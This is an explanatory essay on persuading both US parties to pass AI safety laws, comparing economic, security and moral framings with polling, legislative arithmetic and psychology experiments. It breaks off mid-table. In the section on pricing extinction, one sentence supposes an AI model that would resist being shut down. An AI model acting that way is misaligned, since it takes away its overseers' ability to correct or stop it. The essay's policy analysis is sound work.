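# Economic and moral arguments for AI safety policy: which ones win support from both parties, and at what cost

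## What framing means, and why AI safety laws need both parties

AI safety policy covers laws and proposed laws meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most American proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They combine several measures, which might require developers to write safety plans, let outsiders test their models, report dangerous incidents to the government, or pay for damage their models cause. Some bills would also let officials stop a release. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the technology-governance specialist Nuala O'Connor sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on safety plans and incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to go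 much further, with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

Even the milder measures need votes from both Democrats and Republicans. Supporters disagree about how to win those votes, and much of their disagreement is about framing.

### Frames and named harms

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one reason for caring about it over others. An economic frame stresses jobs, prices, growth, investment or liability. A security frame stresses national defence, foreign rivals, terrorism or weapons. A moral frame stresses right and wrong, such as duties to children or future people, or respect for human dignity.

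One bill can include all of these. An example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress that September. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) whenever the department asked. The bill would ban anyone from releasing such a model without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers that took part could still sell a model that did poorly in the tests.

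A supporter with an economic frame would say that Congress needs hard data before AI upends the labour market, and could note that the bill counts a "significant erosion" of economic competition and healthy labour markets as an adverse incident. A supporter with a security frame would say that a foreign adversary or terrorist group could turn a model into a weapon, so the government should first test models under classified conditions. Hawley and Blumenthal mixed these two defences when they launched the bill. In their statements in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), Hawley cited national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal cited threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. A supporter with a moral frame might say that no company has the right to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it, especially children,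 so it owes the public an honest test before it sells a model. Neither senator made this argument in those statements, unless their mentions of civil liberties count.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, treated the same three frames (economic, geopolitical and ethical) as the most prominent in American AI policy. Schiff used time-series models to test whether public talk about AI came before similar talk by lawmakers, comparing about five million tweets from members of the public with messages from the 115th and 116th Congresses (2017 to 2021). It did for AI in general, but among the separate frames this held only for economics, and not for ethics. This is modest support for the economic frame, because tweeting about an issue is very different from voting on it and the data stop almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

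A frame is easily confused with a named harm, which is the danger that a speaker says could happen. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an article on MIRI's website, praised the senators' bill as a step toward preventing "catastrophic and existential risks". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence.) The article named a different harm from the ones the senators put first, but naming a harm doesn't settle which reason to give for preventing it. Extinction can be presented as a security threat, to be handled like nuclear war by people whose job is defence, or as a moral wrong done to everyone alive and to the generations who would never live. The same is true of lesser harms, as these invented examples show.

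| Named harm | Economic reason to care | Security reason to care | Moral reason to care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass job loss | Wages and tax revenue fall | Unrest at home weakens the country against rivals | Work gives people dignity, and no firm may simply take it away |
| A bioweapon built with AI help | A pandemic wrecks output and trade | Terrorists gain a weapon that once took a state laboratory | Those who could have prevented mass killing had a duty to |
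| Human extinction | All future prosperity is lost | No army can deter the threat | It wrongs the living and denies future people a life |

Confusing the choice of harm with the choice of reason makes evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a pollster finds that voters prefer a message about jobs and wages to one about extinction as a betrayal of our descendants. Perhaps economic reasons persuade better, or perhaps voters just find job loss more believable, and a moral argument about it would have done even better. To find out, the pollster would have to hold the harm fixed and vary the reason, or the other way round. The distinction also matters for drafting laws. An advocate who switches from extinction to jobs may think that only the message has changed, but a law against job loss needs quite different clauses from a law against losing control of a machine.

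### The votes a federal law needs

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but they will still need Republican votes to pass most bills. From January 2027, they will have 56 of 100 senators, counting two independents, and an estimated 259 of 435 representatives (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but a minority can block the vote by prolonging debate (the filibuster), and ending debate normally takes 60 senators. A united Democratic caucus therefore needs four Republicans to bring a bill to a final vote.

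President Trump could still veto a bill that passed both chambers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Lotz (2026) reports in *The new battle for Congress* that Trump told Fox News Democrats could send over fifty bills and get them back "with a nice stamp, veto".

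A bill therefore needs the fewest Republican votes, four in the Senate, if Trump signs it. It can also become law after ten days without his signature, and Lotz reports that the administration might allow this for bills it dislikes but does not want to be seen blocking. Overriding a veto is harder, but in 2021 members of both parties overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill. Winning enough senators for an override may also be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, a Brookings Institution scholar of the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might well win a dozen or more, since few senators sit near the ideological centre. Winning the 31 House Republicans looks like the main obstacle.

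Democrats are weighing five approaches to filibuster reform, but the presidential veto could make even the most sweeping of them useless until 2029, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Budget reconciliation lets some tax and spending measures pass the Senate by simple majority, but those measures are subject to the same veto, and a duty to test AI models is neither a tax nor a spending measure.

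Supporters of an AI bill therefore need to persuade either the president or about forty Republican members of Congress, and an argument that appeals to the general public may persuade neither. Whichever party wins in 2028, majorities will change hands again, and the new majority could undo a law that the other party had forced through.

### Paying now for benefits later

Like pension reform and climate policy, AI safety laws also impose costs well before they bring benefits. The political scientist Alan Jacobs has done the most to explain when governments accept that trade. In *The Politics of When*, Jacobs (2008) uses the term "policy investment" for accepting near-term costs to avoid larger long-term losses. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs 2011) compares about a century of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. According to Jonathan Boston's summary of the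 findings in *Governing for the Future* (2014), governments are most likely to invest when three conditions hold.

Politicians need some electoral safety, meaning that voters will not punish them for the early costs. AI safety laws meet this condition fairly well. Their direct costs fall on a few large companies rather than on household bills, and Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of respondents wanted safety guardrails for AI.

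Political elites also have to agree, broadly, that the policy will bring the promised benefits. This is harder for AI safety than for pensions, because actuaries can work out how many people will retire in thirty years, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe. And if a safety law does prevent one, there will be no visible event to show that it worked.

The least obvious condition is the remaining one, which concerns organised interests. Business groups and unions look further ahead than most voters do, so in principle they should favour investment. But Jacobs argues that they invest only when they can't push the future loss onto another group, which they prefer because it costs them nothing today. Jacobs calls this "delayed redistribution". For example, an AI developer that fears lawsuits in ten years could pay for more testing now, or it could lobby for a cap on damages and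 leave the victims to bear the loss.

Jacobs's main evidence is a contrast between pension reforms in Britain and the United States. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and could pass almost anything, yet her government mostly postponed the pain. It cut future pensions deeply, but the cuts to the earnings-related scheme took full effect only in 2010. In the United States, Congress and the president could block each other, yet politicians imposed costs at once. The 1977 Social Security reform raised taxes by more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year in its first four years, and the 1983 reform imposed tax rises and benefit cuts worth over 0.5 per cent of GDP in the years through 1989. Jacobs argues that every organised group in Washington had an ally who could protect it, so no group could shift the burden onto the others.

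This suggests that many vetoes can push a country toward investment, so needing both parties may not be purely a nuisance. But the mechanism may not carry over to AI, because it requires the potential losers to be organised. Pensioners and employers are organised, while the potential victims of an AI disaster are the general public, including people not yet born. Jacobs also warns that where politicians lack electoral safety and groups cannot shift the burden, the likely result is no law.

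### What happens after a law passes

The fight over a law can continue after it passes. A law is durable if it and its cross-party support survive changes of government. The leading account of durability relies on policy feedback, in which a law, once in force, creates groups that defend or attack it. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, distinguished two mechanisms. A law hands out resources and incentives, which give people a stake in it, and it supplies information and cues that shape how they interpret politics.

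Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading and welfare after Congress passed them, and finds that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of interests around the issue. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik adds that reforms also benefit when firms or consumers make investments that are hard to reverse and only make sense if the law stays. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, is a mixed case: it survived a decade of Republican attacks but lost its requirement to buy insurance, its tax on expensive health plans and its cost-control board. Patashnik partly blames timing, since people saw the costs immediately but waited three or four years for the main benefits.

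Several of Patashnik's points apply directly to AI. Laws with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated losers tend to run into trouble, and a safety law for frontier models has both. Polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will survive, and organised support is a better one, so the 91 per cent figure matters less after enactment than before. Laws are most at risk in their first decade. Patashnik advises making those with weak constituencies last at least ten years, but the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would expire after seven unless Congress renewed it. Feedback could still save such a law, because testing firms would have contracts to protect, and developers that had already paid to comply might not want newer rivals exempted.

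Votes from both parties usually seem to help a law last, but the evidence is mixed. Patashnik cites work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party. But Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, report Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's finding that laws passed when one party controlled the whole government more often keep their original form than laws passed under divided control. Both findings can be true because support for a law is different from party control of government, and a bargain between hostile branches may contain clauses that each side means to fix later. Any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 will come out of divided government, so it will need votes from both parties and may still have the flaws of a compromise.

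### Three views and four questions

Some advocates conclude that the case for AI safety laws should rest on jobs, growth and national security, because the Republicans whose support they need already care about these things. Others would argue from moral duty, because they think people who support a law out of conviction will keep supporting it when their interests change. Sceptics of both approaches think that wording matters much less than party leaders and organised interests, and that better wording won't persuade a senator who has heard from the president or a large donor.

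Four questions divide them:

- What moves voters?
- What moves legislators, who answer to parties and donors as well as to the public?
- What lasts once the majority changes?
- What does the law end up containing: whom it covers, which harms it names, what duties, outside checks and penalties it imposes?

An argument could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, talk of rivalry with China might win the four senators' support for a bill that protects model weights from foreign spies but leaves out the testing.

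## The case for arguing from economic and security interests

Advocates who argue from economic and security interests appeal to goals that senators can share even when they disagree about right and wrong. Republicans and Democrats both have constituents who could lose work to AI, and neither party wants a foreign government to steal the most capable models. Senators can vote for a testing law on these grounds without changing their views of big companies or of what people today owe future generations. Climate advocates reasoned similarly when they hoped that green investment in Republican districts would win over Republican representatives.

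Legislators can also bargain over interests, because interests come in amounts. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, they could change numbers such as the computing threshold, the minimum fine and the expiry date. A senator who finds the bill too harsh could ask for a higher threshold and offer a longer programme in return. Such trades are harder if the sponsors have said that no company may risk people's lives without their consent. Halving the fine then looks like tolerating a wrong, and the sponsors' supporters may call it a sell-out.

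Finally, each side can claim a gain without accepting the other's reasons. At the bill's launch in September 2025, only Hawley cited national security and only Blumenthal cited infrastructure, but both supported the same text.

Some advocacy groups also argue along these lines. The Alliance for Secure AI, which describes itself as bipartisan, lobbies for state and federal safety laws. Its policy manager, Caleb Knapp (2026), argued in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that developers lack clear legal obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction. A company could want that clarity for commercial reasons alone. Knapp praised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed to address transparency, oversight and incident reporting. But he also appealed to more than interests, warning that each lost day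 threatens "not only American interests, but humanity itself". Advocates often mix their arguments, so the practical question is which one to lead with.

### Moral conviction and compromise

The psychological part of the case concerns moralised attitudes, which are opinions that people see as matters of right and wrong rather than of preference or cost. Timothy Ryan's *No Compromise* (2017) found that people with such attitudes oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up material gains.

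In one study, 214 students and 413 online workers gave their views on five issues, including Social Security, same-sex marriage and American troops in Afghanistan. They rated how much each view reflected their core moral beliefs, and later rated a plausible compromise on each issue. Because everyone answered about five issues, the analysis could compare each person's answers across issues. Approval of a compromise was 12 to 15 points lower on a 100-point scale at maximum moral conviction than at minimum, after allowing for how extreme and how important the opinion was. When some participants returned several weeks later, their original conviction still predicted whether they would oppose a compromise.

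Having a personal stake in an issue made no detectable difference. This is probably the most useful result for people who want to argue from interests, because it suggests that voters with something to lose will still accept a deal. But earlier research had found that self-interest plays a fairly small part in political opinions, so appealing to voters' interests might do little to persuade them, even if they are easy to bargain with over those interests.

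In another study, people in a national sample could take up to $4, but only if a group on the other side of the Social Security debate also received money. Sixty-five per cent refused to take anything when that group was the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group, and 44 per cent refused when it was a progressive group. People with stronger moral convictions refused more often, although the statistical evidence for that link was borderline.

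This evidence has two limits for advocates. First, Ryan measured people's convictions but did not change them. Comparing people with themselves rules out general stubbornness as the explanation, but something about an issue could still produce both the conviction and the refusal. Second, the same patterns appeared for Social Security, which is about taxes and benefits, so people can hold moral convictions about economic topics too. An advocate could talk only about jobs and still meet voters who think it is wrong for a company to replace a worker with a machine.

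### How opinions become moral

If moral conviction makes compromise harder, it matters whether advocates create it. Scott Clifford's *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (2019) reports three experiments on food politics, chosen because those debates were still new. People who read persuasive messages, particularly ones that provoked anger or disgust, came to see the issue in more moral terms, and opinion then polarised. Both emotions seemed to help explain the moralising, but only anger seemed to explain the polarisation. The effect of a single message lasted at least two weeks.

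Other researchers have had trouble producing the same effects. In *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*, Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020) made people angry in a large preregistered experiment, but this did not change their moral convictions. (Their attempt to induce disgust failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about disgust.) A master's thesis with 313 participants, Campfens (2020), *Can moral emotional frames polarize your attitude?*, found that online discussions written to convey anger or disgust did not make attitudes more extreme. A thesis is weak evidence, and this one measured a different kind of polarisation, but together these results suggest that making people angry isn't enough; the anger may have to come from an argument about the issue itself.

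This matters for security arguments, which advocates tend to group with economic ones as practical and unemotional. A message about Chinese spies stealing American models might well make people angry, in which case it would carry some of the same risk as a moral message. A message that mainly made people anxious might not carry that risk, since Campfens reports that Clifford found no moralising effect from frames that evoked anxiety.

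*Varieties of Values*, which examined 21 values in an American survey with an embedded experiment, found that people moralise some values much more than others and that the highly moralised ones are more polarising. An advocate worried about division could therefore appeal to a less moralised value instead of giving up moral arguments altogether.

### Moral and cost arguments compared

The most direct evidence comes from *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022), which reports three online experiments with American adults on topics close to AI policy. The first experiment was about crime surveillance technology, and the other two were about hiring algorithms.

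In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of the technology, then said whether they supported it and how far their view rested on their moral beliefs. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to different messages. The control group reread the neutral description, while others read it followed by a case against the technology. The moral versions of this case used words such as harm, misuse, freedom and bias, while the non-moral version argued that the technology was expensive and inefficient. Participants then answered the same questions again. The third experiment took place in one sitting and added measures of compromise.

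The table shows the effect of each message compared with the neutral description. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment and outcome | Moral message | Cost message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance (2,151 people): support for the technology | −0.44 (harm), −0.42 (liberty) | −0.43 |
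| Surveillance: moral conviction | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | −0.10 (borderline) |
| Hiring algorithm (1,590 people): support for the technology | −0.44 | −0.46 |
| Hiring algorithm: moral conviction | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm, one sitting (1,015 people): support for the technology | −0.78 | −0.67 |
| Hiring algorithm, one sitting: moral conviction | +0.55 | −0.20 |
| Hiring algorithm, one sitting: compromise in a bargaining game | −0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |

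The moral and cost messages persuaded people about equally well. But people who read the moral message came to see their view as more of a moral matter, while those who read the cost message came to see it as less of one. If this holds for AI safety, an advocate could win as many supporters with a cost argument and leave them more open to compromise.

The bargaining game tested the last part. Participants chose among six policies, from full use of the hiring algorithm to none, knowing that their partner held the opposite view. They earned money only if both chose the same policy, and a policy closer to the partner's view paid the partner more. Readers of the moral message conceded less than the control group did. The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the control group would concede more about 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the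 message had made no difference.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, however, readers of the cost message were no more willing to compromise than people who had read only the neutral description. People who read the moral message were more likely to back a political candidate who refused to negotiate, but the messages made no significant difference to support for a candidate who was willing to. The experiments therefore give advocates a modest reason to avoid moral arguments, but they provide little evidence that cost arguments make people more willing to compromise.

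In exploratory analyses of possible explanations, Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that the moral message made people angrier and more disgusted, as Clifford's account would predict, while the cost message made them think more about money. People who thought more about money tended to have weaker moral convictions. The researchers did not manipulate the emotions separately.

The results are hard to apply to AI safety because the messages varied the harm as well as the reason for caring about it. One group read about bias, and the other read about waste. A cleaner test would have used the same harm for both, for example by telling one group that biased hiring is unjust and the other that it leads to expensive lawsuits. None of the messages made a security argument. The researchers also measured opinions right after people read the messages, so nobody knows whether the difference between moral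 and cost arguments would have survived a month of news coverage or a reply from the other side.

The participants were also members of the public. A legislator who negotiates for a living may be able to make a moral speech and still bargain over a bill's clauses, but voters who heard the speech might punish the legislator for compromising.

### When opponents also talk about growth and China

Companies that oppose regulation also use economic and security arguments. In May 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. According to a Bloomberg caption printed with Knapp's article, they mainly wanted to remove regulation that they said slowed their companies' growth and sent business to China.

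Economic and security arguments are broad enough to appeal to both parties, but this also lets both supporters and opponents of regulation use them. That is probably the most serious problem for the interest-based case. An advocate who agrees to judge a testing law by its effect on growth and the race with China has to win a factual dispute over how much the law would slow American developers, and those developers hold most of the figures.

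Advocates can answer objections to a bill one clause at a time. A duty to protect model weights from theft helps the United States against China even if it slows developers a little, because a stolen model gives away the lead that developers spent money to gain. Clear federal rules might save companies legal costs. These replies are weaker for a clause that lets officials delay a release, since that clause does conflict with speed. Advocates can also point out that moral arguments are no harder for opponents to use, since an opponent could claim a duty to the patients whom faster AI research might cure.

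Advocates who tell voters that safety laws are a way to beat China will also find it harder to defend a safety agreement with China. Knapp noted in August 2026 that the Trump administration had banned imports of new Chinese humanoid robots and was also planning a September summit on AI risk with Xi Jinping, China's president.

### What happens when the forecast changes

An economic argument depends on a forecast, so if advocates justify a law by predicting mass unemployment and unemployment stays low, opponents can ask for repeal. They can ask sooner if compliance costs twice as much as promised.

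People who favour economic arguments can answer that laws should change with the evidence, and that a law with adjustable thresholds can do so without being repealed. Moral arguments also depend on forecasts, since a duty to prevent a disaster is pressing only if the disaster could happen. Patashnik's work on reforms suggests that a law's survival depends more on who has invested in it than on whether its original justification still holds. These answers are good for forecasts about wages or compliance costs, which officials can measure each year, but weaker for forecasts of a rare disaster, because decades without one would be consistent with both a tiny risk and a large one.

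An invented example shows how much rests on the assumptions. Suppose a testing law costs $4 billion, paid today. Without it, there is some probability of an AI disaster in thirty years' time that would do $10 trillion of damage. The law cuts that probability by a tenth, so that a 1 per cent risk becomes 0.9 per cent. The value today of the damage it prevents is:

probability × 0.1 × $10 trillion ÷ (1 + discount rate)³⁰

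The discount rate sets how much less a future dollar counts for each year of delay. At 3 per cent, a dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today.

| Probability of disaster without the law | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $0.7 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1% | $7.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10% | $74 billion | $41 billion | $13 billion |

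The law is worth its $4 billion cost at all three discount rates if the risk is 10 per cent, and at none of them if the risk is 0.1 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, the law is easily worth the cost at a discount rate of 1 per cent, barely worth it at 3 per cent, and not worth it at 7 per cent. To break even at those rates, the risk has to be at least 0.5 per cent, 1 per cent or 3 per cent respectively. An opponent who accepts that the danger is real can therefore still defeat the argument by showing that the advocate's estimate of the risk is a few times too high.

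If the disaster were five years away instead of thirty, a 1 per cent risk would justify the law at all three discount rates, with benefits between $7.1 billion and $9.5 billion. Advocates who expect dangerous systems soon can therefore mostly ignore the argument about discounting. They still have to address the argument about probability, which is hard to settle because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

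### Putting a price on extinction

Extinction fits badly into this kind of calculation. An analyst who valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million would put the loss at $80 quadrillion, or 8,000 times the damage in the example above. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the $4 billion law would then be worth passing if the risk of extinction were just over one in a million, and a $4 trillion law would be worth passing at about 0.12 per cent. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born would lower the required risk further.

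Most legislators would reject those results, with some justification. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a hundred thousand from a risk of one in ten million for an event that has never happened, yet only the first would justify the $4 billion law. A price per life is also based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and it isn't clear that multiplying it by the whole population gives a meaningful number.

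An advocate could instead argue from security. Governments pay for armies without agreeing on how likely an invasion is, and they could pay for model testing without agreeing on how likely an AI disaster is. An advocate could also leave out extinction and argue from a smaller disaster, such as an attack on the power grid, that the same tests might help prevent. This works only to the extent that the same tests cover both risks. A test for whether a model can help a terrorist attack the grid may not reveal whether it would resist being shut down.

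## The case for arguing from moral duty

People who argue from moral duty say it is wrong for a company to release an AI system that endangers people without their consent, even if the expected gains exceed the expected losses, just as it is wrong for a doctor to experiment on unwilling patients even if the results would help others.

Arguing from moral duty avoids some of the problems that extinction creates for a cost calculation. Nobody has to price eight billion lives or pick a discount rate, because killing someone in thirty years wrongs them as much as killing someone tomorrow. The argument still needs a rough estimate of the risk. Drivers put strangers in slight danger without asking them, and few people think driving is wrong, so some risks must be too small to need consent. But a senator who thinks consent is needed only for risks above, say, one in ten thousand can vote for a testing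 law without deciding whether the risk of disaster is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

### Supporters who turn down money

Some people in Ryan's study seemed to turn down money out of moral conviction. Such people are hard to bargain with, which is also a reason to want them as allies. AI companies can offer a lot to politicians who might regulate them. Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Sanders challenged AI chief executives to stop funding super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) to oppose candidates who want serious rules. A legislator whose voters see AI safety as a matter of right and wrong has more to fear from giving in to pressure from AI companies.

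Moral conviction might also give the future victims of an AI disaster organised defenders, which long-term policy needs on Jacobs's account. Churches, unions and parents' groups already have members and staff, and a sense of duty can lead them to act for outsiders. Religious conservatives and progressives acted on such a duty when they jointly backed the American AIDS relief programme, which mostly helped people who could not vote in American elections.

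The experimental evidence supports this argument only weakly, because turning down $4 in Ryan's experiment is little evidence that someone would give up a job for the same conviction.

### Sanders, Bannon and the churches

The best-known attempt to build such an alliance on AI is the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, organised it. Sanders spoke there, followed by Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Trump's White House. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the event also attracted religious leaders from several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, was also due to speak.

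The institute had already published a shared platform, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It contains 33 principles, and 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The signers include Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers and the progressive advocacy group Public Citizen. The institute's Max Tegmark called this mix striking in an interview printed by Dawn. The signers want humans to keep control of AI, companies to stop exploiting children's emotional attachments, and courts to be able to jail executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. They also want AI to leave room for family, friendship and faith.

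The economic principles are much vaguer. Signers agree that AI companies should get no bailouts and that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", but not on how to share them. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the principles and attached its own statement calling for stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining. A conservative who opposes both could still sign the main text. This is what advocates of moral arguments mean when they say duty can unite people who share no economic programme.

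Sanders and Bannon disagreed, however, about how to deal with China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Curi reports that both men attacked the power of technology companies, so their alliance may depend as much on a common opponent as on a common duty.

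How many Republican votes the alliance can bring is also unclear. Bannon has no vote in Congress, and the next prominent politician to back a pause, a day after the Assembly, was a Democratic senator, Elizabeth Warren (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Republican leaders had already answered with security arguments. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that rushing to regulate would mean losing "the race to China", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

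Religious leaders may be more likely than Sanders to persuade Republicans. In a letter praising Trump's leadership on AI, evangelical leaders supported tools that cure disease but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", The Christian Post reported. They asked for a presidential advisory council that would include people of faith. More than 40 Catholic and evangelical figures also opposed Trump's 2025 budget bill, partly over its AI provisions, according to The Christian Post. Later that year, a group of faith leaders wrote to both parties' leaders in Congress to oppose preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. In July 2026, the Vatican hosted a meeting where 30 Nobel laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers helped produce a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the meeting as an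 outgrowth of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### A bill about human dignity

The moral argument for protecting human dignity has already won sponsors from both parties in the U.S. Senate. In July 2026 the Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Raphael Warnock, a Baptist pastor, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). It would create a 17-member Commission on Human Dignity, drawn from fields such as philosophy, religion, science and law. The commission would hold hearings, review federal science programmes and report to Congress and the president every year.

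Its first responsibility would be to defend the dignity of the human person "without regard to capability or condition". National Review (2026) asked whether people have dignity because they are human or must earn it through particular abilities, and this wording implies the former. It is also easy to support for different reasons. A progressive might read it as protecting disabled people and a religious conservative as protecting the unborn, and both could vote for the bill without agreeing on which reading is right.

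The two sides also don't have to agree on what an AI company must do. The commission would be "advisory only", with no power to issue rules or compel anyone to act. It would close in October 2032. For five years it would get $2 million a year, which equals two days of the minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Even this bill came with an appeal to national interest. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, Cruz said new technologies could strengthen "America's position on the global stage", while Warnock spoke of the "problems and perils" of AI. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) reported mixed reactions from outside experts. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, fully supported the proposal but wanted AI developers to take part.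 Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, objected that its focus on bioethics left out job losses, deepfakes and data centres, which worry most people more.

The bill shows how two senators can sincerely share a value and still sponsor a bill that imposes no duty on anybody. But one bill isn't enough to show that moral arguments produce weak laws, since Cruz may have agreed to sponsor this one because it was weak.

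### Telling supporters about extinction

A separate argument for candour concerns the harm that advocates name. It applies equally to people who prefer economic or security arguments.

The reasoning is that people will accept a drastic measure only if they expect a harm large enough to justify it. A coalition that formed over chatbots and children will support age checks, and one that formed over jobs will support retraining. Neither has much reason to support halting frontier AI development, which is far more drastic than those problems seem to warrant. Advocates who privately fear extinction could therefore spend years building a large coalition that won't support the one law they consider adequate. Their supporters might also feel used on learning what the advocates had believed all along. The campaign group ControlAI instead briefs legislators directly about extinction.

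The Pro-Human coalition is a partial counterexample. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* never mentions extinction. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. Yet its signers want to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69 per cent wanted the same kind of prohibition. This suggests that people can support a very large measure without being warned about extinction.

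But it is easy to sign a declaration or answer a poll. The real test of support is a bill such as the one that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a week after the Assembly. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Signers who worry mainly about chatbots might think the bill goes too far.

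The dispute over China is probably the best evidence for candour. If the danger is that American companies will dominate ordinary people, the United States can restrain those companies and still try to beat China, as Bannon wants. But if the danger is that a superintelligent system will kill everyone, a Chinese system is as bad as an American one, and the United States would find it very hard to avoid some agreement with China. A coalition that doesn't discuss extinction can put off choosing between these positions only until it has to write a law on superintelligence.

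Advocates who would rather start small can reasonably reply that an early law about child safety or testing could create agencies, expertise and organised supporters, which would make a stronger law easier to pass later. But people who expect dangerous systems within a few years don't think there is time for this.

### Arguing from the audience's values

Advocates who argue from duty have to decide whose idea of duty to use. Moral reframing means defending a policy with the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. Most research on reframing draws on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, while conservatives put more weight on the other three, which psychologists call the "binding" values.

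Someone who wanted to persuade a conservative congregation to support a testing law might proceed like this:

1. Keep the policy fixed. The law still requires independent tests before a company releases a model.
2. Find out what the congregation values, by asking or by guessing from its politics.
3. Look for a real connection between the policy and one of those values. People who believe that parents, not companies, should raise children have a reason to want someone to test chatbots that befriend children.
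4. Make the whole case in those terms, and leave out language about equality or corporate greed that the audience associates with the other party.
5. Compare the result with a neutral message as well as with the usual argument. Otherwise the new message may look persuasive only because the usual one puts people off.

If this works, the listeners come to see the policy as something their own values already support.

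The first major test, Feinberg and Willer's *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013), found that liberals saw the environment as a moral issue and conservatives did not. Newspaper opinion pieces and public-service advertisements mostly argued from harm and care, which appeal more to liberals. When the researchers wrote a message about purity instead, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

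The same pair published four persuasion experiments on other issues in 2015. The table shows the gains in points on a five-point scale. Except where noted, they compare the reframed argument with the usual one.

| Policy and sample | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Gain in the target group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal health care (258 people) | Fairness: health care is a right | Purity: more uninsured people means more disease | Conservatives: +0.38 for the Affordable Care Act, +0.26 for universal care (borderline) |
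| High military spending (306) | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Liberals: +0.52 |
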